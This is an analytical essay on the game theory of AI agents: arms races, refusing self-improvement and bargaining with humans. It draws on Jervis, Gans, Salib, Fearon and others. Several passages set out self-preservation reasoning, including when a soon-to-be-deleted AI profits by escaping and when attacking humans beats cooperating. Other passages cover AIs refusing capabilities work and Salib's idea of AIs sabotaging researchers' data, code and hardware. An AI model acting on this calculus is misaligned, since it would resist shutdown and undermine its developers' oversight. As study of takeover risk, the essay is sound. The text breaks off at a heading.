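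Dam proves that in this example, striking is guaranteed to be the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the chance of a hidden agent acting at 44.5 per cent or less. With two hundred later steps, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. An agent that takes hypothetical enemies seriously should therefore do the same for hypothetical witnesses. Above the limit, whether striking or waiting is better depends on what the hidden agents would do. The proof also covers only attacks, and an agent that quietly adds computers may provoke nobody.

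### Hold and Grow

A small game shows when mistrust is enough to start a race. Two agents each choose either to hold, staying at their present strength, or to grow, improving themselves and gathering resources. The table gives one agent's payoffs in invented units. The other agent's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| The agent's choice | Rival holds | Rival grows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
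| Grow | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that growing alone is worth 3. The agent becomes safe from its rival but uses up resources and loses the benefits of a peaceful neighbour. If it believes the rival will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 4*p* and growing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding is better only when *p* is above 2/3. An agent that knows nothing about its rival and treats the rival's two choices as equally likely should therefore grow, since holding is worth 2 and growing is worth 2.5.

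Schelling's work offers a shorter way to reach the same answer. If an agent grows when its rival would have held, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. If it holds when its rival grows, it loses 2. It should therefore hold only if the odds of the rival growing are below 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose that an agent gets 5 by growing alone, perhaps because it can take over the rival's resources. Growing is then better whatever the rival does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. Even an agent that fully trusts its rival to hold will therefore grow. Both agents end up with 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held.

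Jervis used the same two games to describe relations between states. When the payoff for growing alone is 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. When the payoff is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other's restraint. The stag hunt ends when the payoff for growing alone reaches 4, which is what each side gets if both hold. As the payoff approaches 4, each side must be much more confident that the other will hold, with 80 per cent confidence required at 3.5.

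An agent may not know which game its rival is playing. Suppose both agents would get 3 from growing alone, but each thinks the other might be the kind that gets 5 and always grows. If each puts that chance at 30 per cent, both can still hold, because each expects the other to hold with a probability of 70 per cent. At 35 per cent, both grow. This is Schelling's sudden change again, and it can start a race even if neither agent wants one.

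*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* applies similar reasoning to humans and a single AI. Humans can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting humans who trust it, peace is unstable. The paper conjectures that among several AIs, a single one that would gain by seizing power could draw all the others into an arms race. This is true in the two-agent game above. If one agent gets 5 from growing alone and the other knows it, the other must grow too or end up with 0.

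More rivals make holding harder. Suppose two rivals decide independently, and the growth of either would leave the agent with 0. The agent then needs the probability that both hold to be above 2/3, so if they are equally trustworthy, each must hold with a probability of at least about 0.82. With ten rivals, each must hold with a probability of at least about 0.96. Turchin and Denkenberger list several peaceful alternatives, including creating thousands or millions of AIs that balance each other. In this game, that works only if no single AI could do much harm by growing. The required probability for each rival is also lower if the rivals tend to choose alike. Two copies of the same program that always make the same choice count as one rival, so the threshold returns to 2/3.

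### What would decide between the games

An agent needs less trust to hold if it would lose less when its rival grows anyway. If it would then get 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, it needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold too, and if it would get 1.5, only 33 per cent. Jervis thought that fear of being left behind in this way was the main driver of the security dilemma, since a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. An AI with backups that no rival can reach could safely wait for clear evidence of a threat. Jervis warned that protection calms others only if it is passive, so an agent that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else still frightens them.

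Jervis also thought a race was most likely when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell whether a rival was preparing to attack or defend. Much of what an AI would want could serve either purpose. The same processors can play chess, check backups for errors or search a rival's software for flaws. An offline backup, however, threatens nobody. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves at cyberattacks more than at defence, conflict between AI systems could become easier to wage and more widespread. Agents could also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Most of Europe's leaders believed before the First World War that attack did. Jervis argued that if they had known how strong defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

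The value of growing alone depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a state only a few months behind in AI could end up many generations of technology behind, and that the leader could then safely disarm it. If so, growing alone might well be worth 5. If rivals catch up quickly, the leader has used up resources and made enemies for a brief advantage, and 3 may be too high a value.

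Growth may also be dangerous in itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would prefer both to refrain, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what the paper calls a trust dilemma. An AI faces a similar danger if its successor might abandon its goals. Suppose that growing alone would be worth 5 if it succeeded, but that any growth has a 40 per cent chance of leaving the agent with nothing. Growing alone is then worth 3 on average and mutual growth 1.2, so the agent should hold if it thinks its rival is more than about 55 per cent likely to hold too. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of failure exceeds 20 per cent.

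Finally, trust is easier when agents can see what their rivals are doing and have time to respond. Jervis recommended inspection and splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal is noticed and gains little. AI agents might find both difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide its growth until nobody can stop it, so a rival that appears to be holding back may still be growing. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a war between AIs to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which they attribute partly to high-speed automated trading. They think two AIs could go from stable competition to open attack within minutes or even milliseconds, leaving people no time to intervene.

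## Why an agent might refuse to improve itself

An agent that makes itself stronger to keep up with its rivals may produce a successor more dangerous to it than those rivals. People worry about powerful AI because it could have goals that conflict with theirs and enough power to get its way. An agent about to build a successor has the same worry, unless it can be sure the successor will share its goals. Gans put this idea into an economic model in 2018. Salib argued for it at greater length, without equations, in a paper dated May 2024, after posting a first version a year earlier.

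### An economy where the strong take from the weak

Gans starts from a "jungle economy", a model the economists Piccione and Rubinstein devised in 2007. In it, a stronger agent takes whatever it likes from a weaker one, whereas in most economic models people get what they want by trading. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together.

Each human in the model has a strength *s*, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and owns an amount *f*(*s*) of a single resource. One AI owns nothing at first and wants only to make paper clips. If the AI is stronger than every human and could use more of the resource even if it already had almost all of it, then it takes everything in the only equilibrium (Proposition 1). An AI that could make paper clips only from certain metals would leave other materials alone, so Gans lets it spend resources on learning to use those other materials.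 It keeps spending until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit usable.

The AI also has to become strong. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and lets the AI take the resources of every human weaker than *y*, so it chooses *y* to maximize

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

Under Proposition 2, the AI goes all the way to *y* = 1 if either of two conditions holds. The first is that a small increase in strength always gains the AI more than it loses. The second is that the net gain from a small increase never rises as the AI gets stronger but is still positive at *y* = 1.

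As an invented example, suppose every human owns the same amount, so *f*(*s*) = 1 and humanity owns 1 in total. If *c*(*y*) = 0.4*y*², extra strength costs at most 0.8 per unit and brings in 1, so the AI overpowers everyone and has 0.6 left for paper clips. If *c*(*y*) = *y*², any strength beyond 0.5 costs more than it brings in, so the AI robs the weaker half of humanity and stops there. In both cases it has to fund each step from what it has already taken, so it must be able to rob the weakest human without spending anything.

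### Why the paper clip AI stays weak

So far, the AI has simply spent resources to become stronger. Gans then asks how it would learn to be strong. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and defends this by analogy with the division of labour, which Charles Babbage had applied to mental work in 1832. He also assumes that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it.

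Proposition 3 states that under these assumptions the paper clip AI will never switch on such a specialist. The paper clip AI has a strength of 0, so a specialist with any strength can take its resources. The specialist's only goal is power, so it would use everything it has to get more. The paper clip AI would then make no paper clips, whereas it would make some if it left the specialist off.

The paper clip AI would still switch on research specialists, because they have no strength and it can withhold resources from them. These specialists would not switch on a power specialist, for the same reason that the paper clip AI would not. Gans concludes that such AIs might get very good at making paper clips but would have to trade for their materials, which would leave humans no worse off.

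The paper clip AI could try giving the specialist a better goal, such as gathering resources and handing them over. Gans doubts that this would work. Once the specialist had finished, it would have no further purpose and ought to switch itself off. But it could not be certain that nobody would need it again, and it could not undo a shutdown, so it would stay on. It might also keep gaining strength in case it needed more later, using resources that its maker wanted for paper clips.

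The proof has a gap that matters for an agent with rivals. It compares making no paper clips with making some, which assumes that the paper clip AI keeps its materials if it does nothing. In a jungle, an AI with a strength of 0 should keep nothing, because any stronger human could rob it. Gans suggests at the end that property rights might protect AIs better than violating those rights would. That may be true in a country with courts, but the case for racing starts with threats from others, which Proposition 3 leaves out.

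Gans acknowledges that much depends on his first assumption. If an AI could learn to be powerful as one integrated system, and could commit its later self to its original goal, it would face no threat from a separate specialist. Proposition 2 would then apply again, and the AI might take everything. He writes that whether an AI can make that commitment is "not a question this paper can answer". General-purpose models now learn to write code, argue and plan within a single network, so an AI that could grow only by employing specialists looks less plausible than it did in 2018.

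### Why copying the objective may not copy the goal

Salib calls the 2018 model's assumptions highly debatable and tries to argue without relying on them. He claims that even an AI that retrains itself without creating a second agent has reason to fear self-improvement.

An AI seems at first to have an advantage over humans here. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, but an AI's developers trained it with an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the AI might be able to copy that formula into its successor.

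An exact copy of an AI's formula may not give its successor the same goal, because the formula may refer to whichever AI is running it. Suppose the formula gives an AI credit for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with the same formula gets credit only for its own paper clips, so it competes with the original for steel. A formula that gave credit for every paper clip in the world would avoid this problem, but Salib expects developers not to use one because it would teach an AI very little. The score would rise whenever anyone made a paper clip, whatever the AI had done.

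Even if its successor runs on the same reward formula, stored in the same place, the original AI may not care about that formula. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and the AI may come to want something that merely accompanied the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Salib compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want food and sex, and learning about evolution has not changed that.

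Salib also describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open chests, each of which took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

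He gives three reasons to expect this in capable AIs generally. First, many different goals produce the same behaviour in training, and the AI tends to keep whichever one it picks up first because that goal already earns rewards. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around. People, for example, don't plan their mornings by estimating how many descendants each choice will produce. Third, an AI that cares about the score itself may try to cheat, and developers discard AIs that they catch cheating.

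Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the formula's standard but disastrous by the original's, because it will use up the world's metal without bending any. The original cannot simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers in a network it cannot interpret. Salib concludes that alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

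### Which ability comes first

An agent will refuse to improve itself only if it recognizes the risk. Salib therefore distinguishes three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. These abilities could emerge in any of six orders.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
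| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the order in the third row because he thinks easier abilities will usually come first. To recognize the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be good at machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. His evidence is that most people can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and nobody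 has solved alignment. He adds that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk but did not seem to be much good at research.

He also considers whether AIs might gain these abilities in a more dangerous order. If they learned to align successors before they learned to improve themselves, alignment would have to be the easier task. Humans can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. If AIs learned alignment even before they understood the risk, it would have to happen more or less by accident, perhaps because all sufficiently capable agents come to accept the same moral principles. He thinks both of these worlds would be fairly safe, but he rates the danger as moderate or high if self-improvement is easier than recognizing the risk.

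This answer assumes that alignment is the same problem for AIs and humans. An AI might learn to build successors that share its goals by running thousands of tests on copies of itself, while humans might still have no idea how to build an AI that shares human goals. The AI would then have lost its reason to refuse, but its progress would not have helped humans align AI.

An agent that recognizes a danger may also fail to act on it, as the people who run AI companies demonstrate. GPT-4 could recite the argument, but that is weak evidence of what it would have done with an opportunity to train a successor. In an interview on the Lawfare podcast, Salib made a more modest claim than his paper's title suggests. He said that if awareness of the risk comes first, the danger of runaway self-improvement should be somewhat lower than in the standard story.

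### A plateau at human level

Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". An average human can see the danger, so an AI clever enough to improve itself should see it too. It would be no better than humans at alignment, so it would stop improving itself until it had solved that problem. Humans would be working on the same problem with about the same ability, and he thinks they would have a real chance of solving it first.

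AI progress has not levelled off since Salib wrote, but this does not properly test his prediction, because people still decide whether to train the next model. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. That proposal came from the people who make Claude, so it is not evidence of whether Claude would choose to stop. Salib does not count people using AI tools to build better AI as self-improvement, and he warned that people could waste the pause by continuing to advance AI themselves.

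An AI's reluctance to improve itself might not be visible. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim addresses his argument largely to AI systems of the near future. He tells them that they are building replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company developing them will try to set the replacements' goals and will discard each model once it has a better one. But he concedes that a company can punish refusal, or keep trying until it gets a model that does not refuse. A model that helps build its successor may therefore never have objected, or its developers may have trained it to stop objecting. A fairer test would need a capable system with a real choice about whether to train a successor, and developers who had not rewarded it for agreeing.

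A reader who replied to Manheim's post pointed out that training would also push AIs doing research at these companies to believe whatever made them productive, including that existing methods would align their successors well enough. If so, an AI could understand the general argument and still think it did not apply to the model it was working on.

Other readers described role-playing exercises in which AIs had refused. In one, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with those of humans, but they declined to build superintelligences they did not expect to control. In another, the American AI stopped working on capabilities until its company put people it trusted in charge, though it remained willing to sabotage China's progress. People were playing the AIs, so these exercises show only that the argument occurs easily to someone imagining being an AI.

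### Safer ways to improve

An agent can also become stronger without building a new mind. It can add processors and memory, study more, or build tools that each do one job. If the chess program from the earlier examples buys a better library of openings, its goals are very unlikely to shift away from chess.

Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe kind of improvement, but argues that an AI might need to do a great deal in the physical world to get it, perhaps even build a chip factory, and that people might notice and stop it. But an AI that can pay for processors does not need to build a factory. Salib also argues that a large increase in speed could itself change an agent's priorities. For example, a simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find it hard to deal with slow physical objects and might come to care about other things. This argument seems weaker for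 a chess program, which has no life in the physical world that could come to feel slow.

An agent could get more work done by copying itself, but Salib raises two objections. Copies that each want to bend metal personally are rivals, and large groups, such as companies and governments, often act against the wishes of their members. The agent could reduce both problems by giving each copy a single task, deleting it afterwards and forbidding it to copy itself. It could also test a change on an isolated copy before adopting it, though a copy cleverer than its tester might hide a change in its goals until the test was over. If the agent instead changed itself directly and kept a backup, something other than the altered agent would have to decide when to restore it, because the altered agent would have as much reason to protect its new goals as the original had to protect the old ones.

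In one of the longer replies to Manheim's post, a commenter argues that careful self-improvement could be fairly easy for the first AI that matches a top human researcher. The best known method for producing such an AI would be the one that had just produced it, so a second run with small changes should give something quite similar, whereas humans are trying to put their values into a very different kind of system. The AI could also learn as people do, by choosing better things to study. The commenter admits that this would be slower than improving recklessly, but expects that an AI with a lead of a few months would have enough time.

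An agent can improve itself greatly through small steps, and safe changes that make it cleverer may help it check riskier ones. But the risk of error accumulates with each step. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals, and the agent never notices an error, the chance that it still has those goals after 50 steps is only about 61 per cent. Careful self-improvement therefore depends on the agent being able to detect and correct mistakes along the way.

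An AI that wants only paper clips could perhaps check whether a successor shares its goal more easily than an AI that cares about everything people value. If so, fear of a successor would hold back the well-meaning AIs but not the paper clip maker. It is unclear how large this advantage would be, because the main difficulty may be getting any chosen goal into a trained network and confirming that it is there. In that case, a single goal could be almost as hard to pass on as a hundred. A simple objective function also does not guarantee a simple goal, as the metal-bending AI shows. Simplicity would help most if the AI's goal were written in code that it could read.

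### How danger changes the choice

Whether an agent should refuse also depends on how safe it is without improving. Let *r* be the chance that a successor keeps the agent's goals, *s*₁ the chance that the successor survives, and *s*₀ the chance that the agent survives without improving. If the agent gives no value to a successor with other goals, it should improve when

*r* × *s*₁ > *s*₀

Suppose that *r* is 0.5 and *s*₁ is 0.95, so that improving is worth 0.475. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of surviving as it is should refuse. If rivals or worried engineers reduce that chance to 30 per cent, it should improve, even though its successor still has a 50 per cent chance of abandoning its goals. Fear of a successor can therefore restrain an agent that is fairly safe, but it does much less to restrain one already in serious danger.

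This creates a difficulty for Manheim. He tells AIs that their companies will discard them anyway, which makes *s*₀ very low. If *s*₀ is 0.05, the agent should accept a successor with only a 6 per cent chance of keeping its goals. His argument still works if the company's control over the successor's training makes *r* even lower. It also works if the agent can avoid replacement by refusing, but a company that can retrain it may not give it that option.

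The inequality includes only survival, but most agents in these arguments also want to achieve something. If an improved agent would achieve *g* times as much, the left-hand side becomes *r* × *s*₁ × *g*. With *g* = 2, improving is worth 0.95, so even the agent with a 90 per cent chance of survival should improve. A chess program that expected to play a thousand times as many games after improving should do so if it had more than about a one in a thousand chance of keeping its goal. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for agents with open-ended goals, the ones people worry about most. It is stronger for an agent that gains little from extra ability, or that thinks a successor with the wrong goals would do active harm.

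A successor might also lose only part of what the agent cares about. Suppose that when goal retention fails, the result is still half as good by the agent's standards. In the original example, improving is then worth about 0.71, so the agent should refuse only if its chance of surviving unimproved is higher.

The plateau also depends on when the agent chooses to improve, because an agent that refuses today can work on alignment and improve later. Suppose a year of research would raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.9. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone stops the agent, it has a 78 per cent chance of lasting the year, and waiting is worth about 0.67, compared with 0.475 for improving immediately. At 10 per cent a month, waiting is worth about 0.24. The agent should stop waiting once the monthly risk reaches about 5 per cent, so a pause could end long before anyone had solved alignment.

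### Refusing together

An agent's chance of surviving if it doesn't improve itself depends partly on what the others do. Suppose this chance is 0.9 if a rival also refuses and 0.3 if the rival improves, with the other figures as before. An agent should refuse if it thinks the rival is more than about 29 per cent likely to refuse. In the Hold and Grow game, when growing alone was worth 3, an agent needed to be 67 per cent confident that its rival would hold. Fear of their own successors could therefore keep two agents from racing even if they trusted each other very little.

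This restraint weakens as agents get better at keeping their goals. If *r* is 0.9, the agent should refuse to improve itself only if it is more than 92 per cent confident that its rival will also refuse. If *r* is above about 0.95, it should improve itself whatever the rival does. Research that helps AIs pass on their goals could therefore start a race that had been prevented by uncertainty about whether those goals would survive.

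Salib thinks AIs might be better than humans at agreeing to hold back from improving AI. They might reveal their code to one another, and an AI could guess what an exact copy of itself would do. There would also be few of them at first. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to agree with, and three, five or seven might reach an agreement that dozens of human laboratories could not.

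The number of AIs matters because a single exception may be enough to start the race. If each AI has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 73 per cent with three AIs but only 12 per cent with twenty. The exceptions would also tend to be the AIs that care least about keeping their goals or are most confident that they can keep them. A weaker agreement, such as one that allowed careful self-improvement and banned entirely new successors, might be easier to maintain, but the AIs would still have to be able to tell the two apart.

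People could also keep adding new AIs until an agreement broke down. Salib suggests that the AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or feeding them results that led nowhere. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. The AIs would also have a motive of their own, since people tend to switch off old models when they have better ones.

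But AIs that could quietly hold back every laboratory in the world would already have a great deal of power over people, even if they never became smarter. According to one reply to Manheim's post, if an AI that wants to stay alive tries to stop all research that could replace it, while preventing humans from ever retaliating, this "seems roughly equivalent to taking over the world". An AI that refuses to improve itself may therefore still have a reason to seek power, because it has to stop everyone else from building the successor it was afraid to build.

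## Why agents might bargain instead of racing

An agent that fears its rivals, or the successors they might build, can try to overpower them or reach an agreement. Fighting uses resources and may fail, so an agreement can leave the agent better off even if nobody else shares its goals.

### Conflict or cooperation

Omohundro's drives look most threatening in a very powerful AI, which risks little by fighting. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. He argued that such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to fight.

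His comparison involves three outcomes. Let *C* be the value to the AI of cooperating, *W* the value of attacking and winning, *L* the value of attacking and losing, and *p* its chance of winning. It should attack if

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

For example, people in a world with 100 data centres might offer an AI the use of four in return for its work. If it attacks, it ends up with either all 100 or none. An AI that values every data centre equally should attack if its chance of winning is above 4 per cent. But many goals have diminishing returns, so the hundredth data centre adds much less than the first. If the AI's utility is the square root of the number it controls, the offer is worth 2 and victory is worth 10, so it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent.

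| Utility of *R* data centres | Chance of winning above which the AI rejects an offer of four | Offer needed to deter an AI with a 30 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 4 per cent | 30 |
| √*R* | 20 per cent | 9 |
| *R* / (*R* + 1) | 81 per cent | Less than half of one |

The AI in the bottom row is almost satisfied with very little. Shulman suggested that if people cannot build reliably safe AIs, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands they could satisfy with few resources. They could also credibly commit to treating a cooperative AI so well that it would gain little more by winning. But the agents in the argument for racing mostly belong in the top row, because a program whose goal is a count of chess games or paper clips gains as much from the last data centre as from the first.

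The AI also has to believe the offer. With square-root utility and a 15 per cent chance of winning, attacking has an expected utility of 1.5, so the AI should accept the four data centres only if it thinks people are more than 75 per cent likely to keep their word.

### Why a settlement usually exists

Political scientists have studied states facing the same choice. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

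A stronger player gets a larger share, but both sides can still gain from a deal. If the stronger player has an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to the weaker player, so both gain from any division that gives the stronger player between $60 and $100. The range is always as wide as the two sides' combined costs of war, here $40. It is wider if the players dislike gambling.

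Fearon complained that most explanations of war show why fighting might look attractive but not why the two sides failed to find something better. The argument for racing has the same gap. In the Hold and Grow game, when growing alone is worth 3, both agents do best if both hold. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states in this position would fail to agree on restraint if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other.

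### Why bargaining can still fail

One obstacle is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If both players are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational players with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

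Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile. If humans are certain of winning while an AI puts its own chance at 50 per cent, they will demand at least $80 and it will demand at least $30. An AI that has found a flaw in its developer's security also can't prove that the flaw exists without letting the developer fix it.

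Even when both sides agree on the odds, each may have an incentive to break the deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $40, so the range of stable settlements shrinks to between $40 and $60. If that chance is above 70 per cent, no division is stable, although both players would still prefer many divisions to war.

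Fearon was less convinced that wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided. Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two AIs that want the same supercomputer could likewise take turns using it, or draw lots and compensate the loser.

### Shifts in power

A settlement depends on what each side could get by fighting, so it may not last if one side is growing stronger. It can then be rational for the declining side to launch a preventive attack, before its rival becomes more powerful. According to Fearon, the declining side may attack even if it never expects the other to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

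*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed how large and sudden a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose humans and an AI divide the world's output every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 70 per cent chance next year. If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the output. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand 56 per cent, leaving them 44 per cent. Humans who care enough about future years therefore do better by attacking now.

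Both sides would do better under a permanent deal that gave the AI 35 per cent. But the humans know that the AI could demand more next year, which gives them a reason to attack. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot, which would remove this reason.

If *d* is the share of output that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning, a patient rival should attack when

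Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

With *d* at 20 per cent, the humans should attack only if Δ is more than 25 percentage points. If the AI's chance rose only to 50 per cent, the humans would keep 60 per cent of the output by waiting, so they should not attack.

Speed matters because a side that gains power slowly has more time to compensate its rival. Suppose both sides value each year's output at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 30 to 70 per cent within a year, the humans should attack even if the AI offers them all of that year's output. If the same rise takes four years in equal steps, the AI can prevent a war by giving them all the output during those years, and both sides do better than if they fought.

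Some disputes are about power itself, such as Goldstein's example of whether AIs should have a right to improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right would shift some power. That seems too pessimistic. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which every concession strengthens the side that receives it, but the two sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. War breaks out when a small concession causes a large shift in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. An AI and its developers could perhaps negotiate over self-improvement in small steps. But Goldstein cites research in which language models gained some abilities abruptly as their training grew, so even a small step could shift power a lot.

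### Agents on the way up and on the way out

An agent that expects to grow is in most danger while still weak, because others have a reason to stop it before it becomes strong. It could hide its growth or try to get through the dangerous period quickly, but either would encourage a race. Fearon noted that a rising state can also gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. In Powell's setting, an AI that held its chance of winning at 50 per cent would get 40 per cent of the output in peace, compared with an expected 24 per cent if the humans attacked immediately. It would therefore gain by growing less, provided the humans could verify that it had done so.

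An agent whose developer is about to replace it is in the opposite position. It may have a 10 per cent chance of escaping today and none once the developer has deleted it. With square-root utility, a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 data centres by escaping is worth 1 and the developer's offer of four is worth 2, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the developer is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its word. An agent that values every data centre equally should try to escape however much it trusts the developer, because its chance of escape is worth ten data centres on average. If the developer offers nothing, even a 1 per cent chance of escape is better than waiting.

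Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threats do little to restrain a misaligned AI, since it already expects its owner to turn it off or reprogram it and further punishment would leave it no worse off. They conclude that people need to offer it something it would lose by attacking.

### Making conquest worth less

A weaker agent can also protect itself by reducing what a conqueror would gain. In his 2007 Summit talk, Omohundro described a method he called "energy encryption". The weaker agent scrambles its usable energy, such as starlight, in a way that only it can reverse. If a stronger agent takes it over, the weaker agent throws away the key and the energy becomes useless, so the stronger agent gains more by trading.

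This could make a large difference to an agent that wants resources. If a winning AI could use only 20 of the 100 data centres, an AI in the top row of the table would reject the offer of four only if its chance of winning was above 20 per cent, rather than 4 per cent. The method does less against an attacker that wants to remove a threat. Once the weaker system has lost, it also gains nothing by throwing away the key and might do better to sell it, so the threat is more convincing if the key destroys itself automatically.

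In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) imagined a more wasteful standoff, which he called "Mutually Assured Distraction". Each agent makes its structure and behaviour so complicated that its rivals use up resources trying to observe and model it. Because every side loses resources this way, they all have an incentive to agree on peace. Omohundro thought that some weaker agents could survive alongside stronger ones because posing a hard problem is easier than solving it. He assumed that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. But that conjecture concerns the hardest cases, so a weaker agent would also need a reliable way to produce hard ones. A stronger agent might also defeat its rival without solving these problems, for example by cutting off its electricity.

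### Law and trade

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less whether future robots share their values than whether they obey a law that both humans and robots can accept. An agent surrounded by others of about the same strength has good reason to want such a law, because some of them might join forces against it. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, humans could keep their property even after robots had far surpassed them.

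Humans have some protection if robbing them would make the robots doubt that their own property was safe. That protection fails if the robots can make a clear exception for humans. Human legal systems have often made such exceptions. Slave owners, for instance, could enforce contracts with one another, while the people they enslaved could not.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. In their model, humans and an AI each get 3,000 from peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An attack by humans could mean shutting the AI down or retraining it. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, like the Hold and Grow game when growing alone is worth 5.

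A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this, because it benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it. A contract not to attack would not work either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Fearon observed that repetition cannot help the gunslingers, since a dead man can't retaliate. Trade can help because each side may gain more by continuing to trade with its partner than by killing it.

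The figure of 1,667 trades makes peace look easier than it is because it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the parties are patient enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains better. For peace to be the better choice at one trade a day, the parties would have to value a reward a year away at more than about 80 per cent of the same reward today. Parties that made thousands of equally valuable trades a day could be much less patient.

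They would also need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade only turns the game into a stag hunt. Each side has to be 99.9 per cent confident that the other will not attack when a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, but only 17 per cent confident when it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would create confidence by showing that humans expect to gain from trade and intend to keep trading.

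They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but none of these groups expected the other to become many times more powerful within a few years.

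### How long a deal would last

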